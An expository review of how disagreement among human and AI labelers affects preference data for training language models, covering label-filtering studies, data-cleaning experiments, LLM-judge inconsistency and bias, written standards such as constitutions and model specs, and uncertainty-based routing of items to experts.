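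The researchers' view deserves more weight on some questions than on others. They know what task they meant to set, and they can often check facts that labelers can't, so they shouldn't accept a wrong number of electors because most people found the answer convincing. They have much less authority over whether a reader would prefer the details or the gist. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default can't capture every preference.

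On questions of taste, the labelers aren't the final authority either, because they are usually guessing what somebody else wants. Researchers could instead ask the person who wrote the prompt. The Reddit dataset allows a rough version of this check, because its human-written summaries came from the people who wrote the posts. In 2019, the labelers preferred the copying model's summary to the poster's own 96% of the time. This doesn't prove that they misjudged what the posters wanted, because people write these summaries to accompany the full post, while the labelers wanted summaries that made sense on their own.

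## Does removing disputed labels help?

Researchers who doubt their labels often delete some of them instead of finding out why people disagreed. They can drop comparisons where labelers disagree, low-confidence labels, or everything from labelers who often disagree with others or with themselves. None of these filters removes labels based on a misreading that everyone shares, because those labels don't look disputed. In the 2019 summarization data, a filter for agreement would have kept many of the labels that favored copying.

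### What the filters remove

Dropping contested comparisons exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer complete summaries to short ones, four labelers judge each pair, and the researchers keep only unanimous pairs. All four choose the complete summary on 0.7⁴ = 24% of pairs and the short one on 0.3⁴ = 0.8%. The researchers lose three-quarters of their pairs, and 97% of the remaining ones favor the complete summary. The fitted reward gap becomes

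ln(0.7⁴ / 0.3⁴) = 4 · ln(7/3) ≈ 3.39

which is four times the gap of 0.85 that the unfiltered labels give. In general, requiring n labelers to agree multiplies the gap by n. If the dissenting labels were slips, the filter has removed errors. If they were opinions, it has nearly erased a minority of 30%.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* points out that such filters assume every item has a single true label. That assumption is reasonable when labelers count how often a name appears in a document, but not when they decide whether a text is sexist, because they draw on their own beliefs to answer. The paper retells the story of a research team that classified television shows by how violent they were. The team focused so hard on agreement that its labels, though consistent, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*,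 which few viewers would have accepted.

Dropping low-confidence labels mostly removes close calls, which help a reward model learn that two responses deserve similar scores. Dropping labelers who disagree with the majority can remove a whole point of view. If three of ten labelers always choose the shorter summary and the other seven always choose the more complete one, dropping the three leaves only labels that favor the more complete summary.

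### Filtering the summarization data

Stiennon and colleagues tried two of these filters, which generally made their reward model less accurate. The first dropped labels below a confidence threshold, set for each labeler so that labels above it would match the researchers' own about 80% of the time. The labels below the threshold were less useful than those above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping labelers with poor agreement rates didn't help either. They give no figures, so the size of the loss is unclear.

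Having less data can't explain much of the loss. In the same study, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so removing half of them at random should lower it by about the same amount. If a filter removes half the data and accuracy falls, the better labels must be adding less than 1.1 points.

Whether an unreliable label helps depends on how unreliable it is and how much weight it gets. Suppose three confident labelers each give the right answer 80% of the time, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two less confident labelers who are right 70% of the time raises this to 90.8%. If those two are right only 60% of the time, it falls to 86.9%, because they sometimes outvote more reliable labelers. Researchers can avoid this by giving each vote a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the chance that it is right. Votes from labelers who are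 right 60% of the time then get a weight of 0.41, and votes from those who are right 80% of the time get 1.39. This method only works for questions with a right answer, but for those, correctly weighted extra labels can't make the result worse on average, and enough of them will improve it.

### Choosing comparisons by their level of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same data to test four ways of choosing training examples. They kept only comparisons with more than one label and built a training set of 2,000 comparisons for each method. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement that matched the original data, and one was chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

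The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also checked whether the models' scores ranked summaries of news articles in the same order as expert ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
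|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On average, the spread did no better here than the highest agreement, and random selection did slightly better than both. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that their random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the spread, yet the correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Such a large difference between two similar training sets suggests that chance affects these results considerably. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is much more convincing, because that set came last in almost every test.

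That result is easy to understand from one comparison, in which labelers split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip. Whichever label goes into the training data is almost no evidence of which summary is better. But a training set made up entirely of such comparisons is an extreme case, and its failure doesn't show that researchers should remove close comparisons from a mixed dataset.

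Gooding and Mansoor think the highest-agreement set has the opposite problem. People agree most when one response is obviously better, so the reward model may learn only superficial differences. When they used each reward model to train a small summarizer, the one from the highest-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The spread gave the best scores on all three. However, Stiennon and colleagues found that on summaries from models trained with human feedback, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

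All four sets contained 2,000 comparisons, so the experiment tests which comparisons to use. Researchers who filter an existing dataset face a different choice, because filtering also leaves them with fewer comparisons.

### Sorting the labels by cause

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to find out what was wrong with labels before removing them. They scored Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with eight public reward models and counted how many agreed with each human label. None agreed with the label in 7.1% of comparisons, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%.

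Reward models can share a bias, so these figures are not error rates. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that a reward model trained on the same data still scored the response labelers had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. A separate language model agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. Different models thus tend to disagree with the same labels, either because those labels are wrong or because the models favor the same kinds of responses.

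Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 comparisons and explain their choices. The options included "both are good" and "both are bad". The researchers then looked for the causes of three problems: labels that all eight models and most of the new labelers rejected, comparisons with two bad responses, and comparisons on which the new labelers disagreed.

| Cause | All models reject the label | Both responses are bad | New labelers disagree |
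|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original labeler | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The samples are small, but mistakes were much more common where all eight models rejected a label than where the new labelers disagreed. Only 2% of the disagreements came from a mistake, and 94% came from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds. Dropping contested comparisons would therefore remove mostly differences in judgment. In one case where all eight models rejected the label, a user asked what to do on a date besides board games, and the original labeler chose the response that suggested board games again.

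To clean the data, the researchers flipped the labels that all eight models had rejected, kept most of the contested ones, and removed harmlessness comparisons on which only one to three models agreed with the label, since these often had two bad responses. Based on the proportions they report, they flipped about 7% of all labels and removed about 8%. Some of the flipped labels were probably opinions, since mistakes explained only 64% of the cases examined.

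They then trained one eight-billion-parameter language model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and rated the first model's answer at least as good on 77% of them. This "win-tie rate" counts ties as successes, so equally good models score above 50% whenever there are ties. They would score 77% if each won on 23% of the prompts and they tied on the other 54%. The margin of error is about eight points. The method had the highest rate of those tested, including simpler filters that removed or flipped labels regardless of why the reward models rejected them.

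### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

A broader test gave less encouraging results. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets and trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each cleaned dataset. Some methods removed or flipped labels that a language model or several reward models rejected. Others selected comparisons by the quality of the prompts or responses. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers.

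In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average score was lower than without any cleaning. Only one method improved it on all four datasets. That method removed comparisons in which more than half of a committee of six reward models rejected the human label:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove if most of the committee rejects the label | Flip instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
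| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing labels scored higher than flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons where both used the same selection rule. Flipping only makes sense if the other response is better. If both responses are harmful, flipping teaches the model to prefer a different harmful response. But on Anthropic's data, flipping scored higher than removal when the label conflicted with all six reward models (6.84 compared with 6.28). This fits the earlier finding that most such labels are simple mistakes.

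Removal may have helped for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee rejected and found many poor prompts, such as plain greetings or requests to write product descriptions without any information about the products. Another method, which didn't use the labels and kept about 6,000 prompts with many distinct topics or intentions, also improved the score on three of the four datasets, though only barely on HelpSteer2. To find out how much of the benefit comes from removing bad labels, researchers would need to compare filters that remove equally poor prompts.

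The best method was also less reliable in other settings. With four other base models, it raised the score every time on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on HelpSteer2 it lowered the score for three of the models and barely changed it for the fourth. Anthropic's labels may have had more room for improvement, since they agreed with the researchers' judgments only about 63% of the time.

For the methods that require choosing how much data to remove, Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. They recommend removing 20% to 30%. But picking the best of four results after seeing the test scores makes a method look better than it is. On UltraFeedback, one of these methods did worse than no cleaning at every setting, and its score fell steadily from 3.99 to 3.73 as it removed more data.

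### When the test favors the filter

A filter can also seem to work because researchers filtered the test set too. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on their cleaned data predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for a model trained on the original data. But they seem to have tested the first model on a cleaned test set and the second on the original one.

This could explain most of the difference. Suppose the original model matches 20% of the labels that cleaning would flip and 40% of those it would remove. To reach 72% overall, it must match about 79% of the rest. If the researchers clean the test set, the same model matches 80% of the flipped labels and is no longer tested on the removed ones. Its accuracy rises to about 79.5% without new training, which accounts for more than seven of the 11 points.

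Testing only on uncontested comparisons can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose 39% of comparisons are contested, as in MultiPref. Model A matches 85% of labels on uncontested comparisons and 65% on contested ones, while model B matches 87% and 55%. Model B scores higher on the uncontested comparisons, but model A scores higher on the full set, 77% to 75%.

Keeping disputed comparisons in the test set limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. If people are evenly divided over a pair, no reward model can match more than half of their labels. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for agreed and disputed comparisons. For disputed ones, they can also check whether the reward model predicts how the labels split, as distributional reward models are designed to do.

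AI judges are another source of bias. If reward models are used to choose which labels to remove and a similar model grades the result, training may only have moved the policy toward answers that such models score highly. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o's judgments and a person's on 50 pairs of answers, but the pairs came from one dataset, so this check can't rule out a bias shared by GPT-4o and the reward models on the other datasets.

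Their two measures also conflicted at times. With a different training algorithm on HelpSteer2, the committee method had a win-tie rate of 70.5% according to GPT-4o, but its average score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to which answers people would prefer.

### Removing inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of removing labelers instead of individual labels. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five labelers for each prompt in PluriHarms and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50 out of 100. They report that filtering out labelers with high inconsistency ratios changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

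They drew these labelers from the full group, the half with lower ratios, or the half with higher ratios. Compared with the full group, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't clear how these counts lead to 18.6%. The 17 changes alone would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150.

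Some verdicts would probably change whichever half the researchers removed. Suppose 55% of labelers consider a prompt harmful. A majority of five randomly chosen labelers will then call it harmful only 59% of the time, so two such groups will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Repeated draws reduce this variation, but any two halves of a group of 100 labelers would still differ. Removing random halves would show how many verdicts to expect to change just because the pool is smaller.

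The filter seems to shift ratings toward greater harm, since the more consistent half of labelers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. A reward model trained on their labels would presumably be stricter. That would be an improvement if the less consistent labelers were careless, but a loss if they had only distinguished more finely between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves a reward model. They also warn that filtering may discard valid labels, and suggest giving doubtful labels less weight instead.

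### Checking labels before deleting them

Researchers could separate a filter's benefit from its side effects by training one reward model on the filtered data and another on data with the same number of comparisons removed at random. They should then test both models on new, unfiltered human labels. Detecting a small benefit requires a large test set. If the two models make different choices on 15% of comparisons, it takes about 5,800 test comparisons to measure the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point. With the 1,267 comparisons that Gooding and Mansoor used, the margin of error would be about two points.

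Researchers can also use the filter to decide which labels to recheck. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking labelers to check their answers when every reward model disagrees with them, and assigning more people to comparisons on which the reward models are divided. Anthropic's dataset has about 160,800 comparisons, so checking the 7.1% that all eight models rejected would take about 11,400 new judgments. Labelers could then correct answers like the board-game one and keep those they still believed were right. They could also mark both responses as bad, and researchers could remove the comparison for that reason, regardless of how many people disagreed.

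## What happens to the disagreement when an AI model does the labeling?

Rechecking thousands of labels takes people a lot of time, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a human labeler. Disagreement remains even when one model gives every label, because judges contradict themselves, pick winners on questions that divide people, and misread instructions.

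### Verdicts that change when the responses don't

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers on public sets of comparisons. For 16 of the judges, the researchers ran each comparison three to five times and swapped the order of the responses. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared, and on 17% in JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of pairs in MT-Bench and 38% in JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

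As with people, repeating a comparison in the same order can miss this problem. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on repeats, yet one position won 69% of the time. When a judge sees a pair in both orders and picks the same response each time, each position gets one win. The imbalance can therefore come only from pairs where the judge switched responses when the order changed. If the judge declared no ties, it switched on at least 38% of pairs.

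*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference answers. The verdicts matched the references on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order of the two responses made no difference, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. The 47–51% was bound to be close to half, since a judge that switches is right in one order and wrong in the other. Averaging the two orders gives these pairs a soft label of 0.5, which is reasonable when the judge's choice depends only on position. The 60–69% is more worrying, because it means even the stable verdicts were often wrong.

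Reported rates also depend on how researchers read the verdict. Some programs look only at the first token (a word or part of a word) that the judge would write. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge didn't start with a verdict. Swapping appeared to change 89.7% of verdicts when they read only the first token, but changed 47.5% when the judge could finish its answer.

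Judges can also vary when nothing else changes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges at temperature 0 gave mixed verdicts on about 21% and 7.5% of items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of good responses, at the default temperature and with the order randomized. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, while a few split almost evenly. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

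Rewording the instructions can change an AI judge's verdicts too. Yagubyan found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, but that seems to be only 5 out of 20. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a better estimate because it subtracts the changes that happen without any rewording. For the judges with a significant effect, rewriting a safety rubric without changing its meaning altered an extra 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when the wording stayed the same.

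An AI judge still disagrees with itself sometimes, but this is easier to measure than in people. A judge that starts afresh each time has no access to its earlier answers, and an extra run costs little. However, if a judge picks A in 35 of 50 runs, the 70% describes only that judge and isn't evidence that 30% of people would prefer B.

### One winner where people are divided

*Diverging Preferences* tests whether a judge notices when people disagree. The researchers gave a judge pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where labels often conflict, and let it declare ties. They then counted how often it named a winner:

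| What the human labelers did | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly declared a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The AI judge picked a winner less often when people saw little difference between the responses, but when people sharply disagreed, it picked one about as often as when they agreed. The researchers think an ideal judge would call disputed pairs ties. That would at least avoid taking sides, but predicting how people would split would preserve more information.

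An AI judge's labels can be more one-sided than human labels, even when each comparison gets only one label. If 70% of people prefer complete summaries to short ones, human labels across many similar pairs will reflect that split, but a judge that always picks the complete summary will give unanimous labels. A reward model trained on the judge's labels can't learn that the other 30% of people disagree.

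When one response in a disputed pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and those that criticized the user's request or values won 65%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22%. Training on these choices could therefore make a model more compliant, or make its refusals longer and more judgmental.

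On ambiguous prompts, responses that asked for clarification also scored lower, averaging 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several readings. The researchers then used one of their distributional reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favored the responses that complied. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

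Six cases is a very small sample, and users may well prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. But if a developer decides that a model should ask when a prompt is unclear, the model's score will fall when it does. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would be fairer to cautious models, though someone would still have to test how models handle those prompts.

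### Can a model predict how people will split?

A judge could instead estimate what percentage of people would choose each response. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on five datasets: one for detecting hate speech, three for classifying emotions, and one, HelpSteer2, for choosing the more helpful chatbot response.

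They compared RLHF models with models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The RLHF models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, while the RLVR models, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, always reasoned at length.

For each dataset, the researchers collected 200 contested items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the labels. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share of labels when the prompt included no example items. A gap of 0.20 means the prediction was off by 20 percentage points. ModernBERT, in the last row, is a small language model that the researchers trained on thousands of items with repeated human labels.

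| Model | Chatbot responses | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| RLHF, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| RLVR | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

Across 50 matched comparisons on contested items, the RLVR models did better only 18% of the time. In the 40 cases the researchers read, RLVR models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while RLHF models considered people with different backgrounds. Making the RLVR models reason longer rarely helped.

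However, this test favors predictions near 50%. The true share on every contested item lies between one-third and two-thirds, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 0.167. Every language-model average in the table has a larger error than that, except ModernBERT's on four of the datasets. The RLVR models may have scored worse partly because their predictions were further from 50%, and such predictions are often correct when people agree. On 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, the RLVR models' predictions were closer to the true shares than the RLHF models' in 62% of comparisons.

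The random items also show how well models can find disputes. For chatbot responses, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.18 for RLHF models that reasoned step by step and 0.14 for RLVR models. The best single result was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in disagreement. Even a perfect model couldn't reach 1, because a handful of labels per item measures disagreement only roughly. But with correlations this low, a model's forecast can't replace collecting several human labels.

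Ni and colleagues also compared asking a model for a percentage with asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. Asking for the percentage gave closer predictions on contested items in 98% of settings. This is further evidence that variation in a model's own answers predicts human disagreement poorly.

### Giving the judge a written standard

LLM judges let developers address divergence from researcher intent more directly. Developers write principles or a rubric, give them to a judge along with the responses, and use its choices as preference labels, rather than relying on dozens of labelers to infer the same standard from a few examples.

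Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a method of this kind since 2023. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for them, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Unlike the previous constitution, which was a list of separate principles, the new one explains the reasons behind them, because the company wants its models to handle situations that no rule anticipated.

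OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how the company tests whether models follow it, but the test is not a source of training labels. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, a conversation and a short case-specific rubric. Under one rubric, for a bot told to reply only with a single haiku, any other reply breaks the rule, even though the user asks for three. The grader scores compliance five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. Guo and Wolfe found that adding rubrics made grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough.

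The team also wrote sample responses that people labeled as compliant or not. If the grader's verdict differed from the human label, the researchers checked whether the rubric was wrong, the grader had misread it, or the person had made a mistake. This is sensible because the human label may not be the intended one.

An AI judge still has to interpret a written standard, and it can misread one just as a person can. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion in rubrics for health conversations while leaving the responses unchanged. A judge that followed the new rubric should have reversed its verdict. Verdicts reversed for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. Judges probably follow ordinary rubrics more often, since reversed medical criteria may sound too unreasonable to follow. But when the instructions conflict with how a judge would otherwise rate an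 answer, the verdict may not show which standard it applied.

Different models also interpret the same text differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports how often models agree on which response a principle favors. One model's answers matched across repeated runs 80.5% of the time, and two different models' answers matched 72.2% of the time. As with people, subtracting the disagreement within a model from the disagreement between models separates wavering from stable differences. Wavering accounts for about 19.5 of the 27.8 percentage points of disagreement between models, and stable differences in interpretation account for the other 8.3.

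AI labelers seem especially likely to disagree when principles are vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models often disagreed about whether a response complied with a rule, such as one asking for "caution and conservative judgment". Adding guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests supplementing principles with human decisions on a varied set of cases, much as earlier rulings give meaning to a broad law. Developers could also use these cases to find where the wording of the principles failed to convey what they meant.

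A misreading also spreads further when an AI judge does the labeling. If one of 40 labelers misreads a rule and everyone does the same amount of work, 2.5% of the labels follow the wrong standard. If the only judge misreads it, all the labels do, and no dissenting labels draw attention to the mistake. A model that shares the judge's misreading may score well because of it. In the Model Spec tests, GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, had the highest compliance, at 89%. It may deserve that score, but grading with another company's model would be a useful check.

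The mistake is easier to fix with an AI judge, though, because researchers can rewrite the principle it was given and run the whole set again. After people mislabel 60,000 comparisons, researchers have to pay for new labels or keep the old ones.

### Which outputs should go to people?

People still have to check some of the judge's work, but the judge's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which outputs to send them. As with reward models, that uncertainty can come from real disagreement among experts or from poor estimates of what experts think, and more labels reduce only the second. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to separate the two.

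The judge first predicts what share of experts would give each label. The method counts this prediction as a certain number of real labels, called its trust. Suppose the judge predicts that 70% would choose the complete summary, and the prediction's trust is 5. The prediction then counts as 3.5 labels for the complete summary and 1.5 for the short one. If three experts choose the short one, the totals become 3.5 and 4.5, and the estimated share for the complete summary falls to 44%.

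A regression on labels the team already has sets the trust for each output. It uses features such as how similar the output is to labeled ones, how confident the judge claims to be, and how much its prediction varies when the prompt is reworded. The method then divides the uncertainty about the next label as

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

where p is the true split among experts, m is the current estimate of it, and H is entropy, which is 0 when the label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. E[H(p)] is the disagreement expected among experts. I measures how much one more label would be expected to reveal about the split, so it represents the judge's ignorance.

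Suppose two outputs each have an estimated split of 50–50 and a trust of 5. The first has no expert labels, and the second has ten, divided five to five. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, so ranking by H(m) can't separate them. The ignorance part is about 0.13 bits for the first and 0.05 for the second. The method ranks outputs by this part and sends the highest, perhaps the top 10%, to experts, so the first output would go ahead of the second, whose experts are already known to be divided.

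Lail tested the idea on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases, which a judge had to infer from descriptions. The ignorance estimate correlated at 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it was nearly complete and the predictions were almost perfect.

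The test on human labels was less conclusive. It used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people according to whether one sentence followed from the other. When 10% of the items went to people, ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty and 8.3 for random choice. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The regression had given nearly every prediction the weight of about five labels, so the ranking mostly followed label counts. The version of the method that Lail had planned to use as the main test also removed more error than total uncertainty, but the difference could have been due to chance.

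For now, a team that wants to learn how experts disagree could probably start with the items that have the fewest labels. The method may do better when a judge knows some subjects much better than others, which this dataset didn't test. The method doesn't separate a labeler's own inconsistency from firm differences between labelers, so it can't replace giving the same labeler an item twice.

Researchers might also want people to review the cases that divide labelers. *BayesJudge* (2026) proposes total uncertainty as a signal for sending items to human reviewers, after finding that it tends to be higher when human labelers disagree. This makes sense if someone has to decide what the model should do, for example whether to refuse a request that half the labelers would allow. A policy decision can settle that case even though another vote won't.

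### Agreement with the majority says little about contested cases

Developers usually defend an AI judge by reporting how often it matches human labels, and the figures can look reassuring. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the MT-Bench labels, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but with their chance rate of one-third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. More likely, the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement on the full set, so much of the apparent agreement comes from dropping the pairs without a clear human winner.

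Other checks explicitly use only easy cases. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labeled the same 100 responses. Where the experts agreed, the AI judge matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most questions. This is good evidence that the judge can apply the categories to clear cases, but it doesn't show how the judge labels items on which the experts differed.

When people split 60–40 and an AI judge has to give one answer, the majority's choice will satisfy the most people. A judge that always gives that answer gets a perfect score against the majority labels, but its answers don't show that 40% of people disagreed. Its score would be the same if the splits were 95–5.

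Measuring a judge's agreement with individuals instead of the majority still doesn't show which side it takes when people disagree. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares response rankings by a model applying the Model Spec with those of about 1,000 people. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time on average, and the company left disagreement among participants to future research. Suppose everyone agrees on 60% of comparisons and people split evenly on the rest. A judge that gets all the agreed comparisons right will match individuals 80% of the time on average, whichever side it takes on the others. A judge that always favored complying with disputed requests would score the same as one that always favored refusing, but the two would train very different models. To tell them apart, researchers need several human labels on each disputed comparison and a record of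 which side the judge took.
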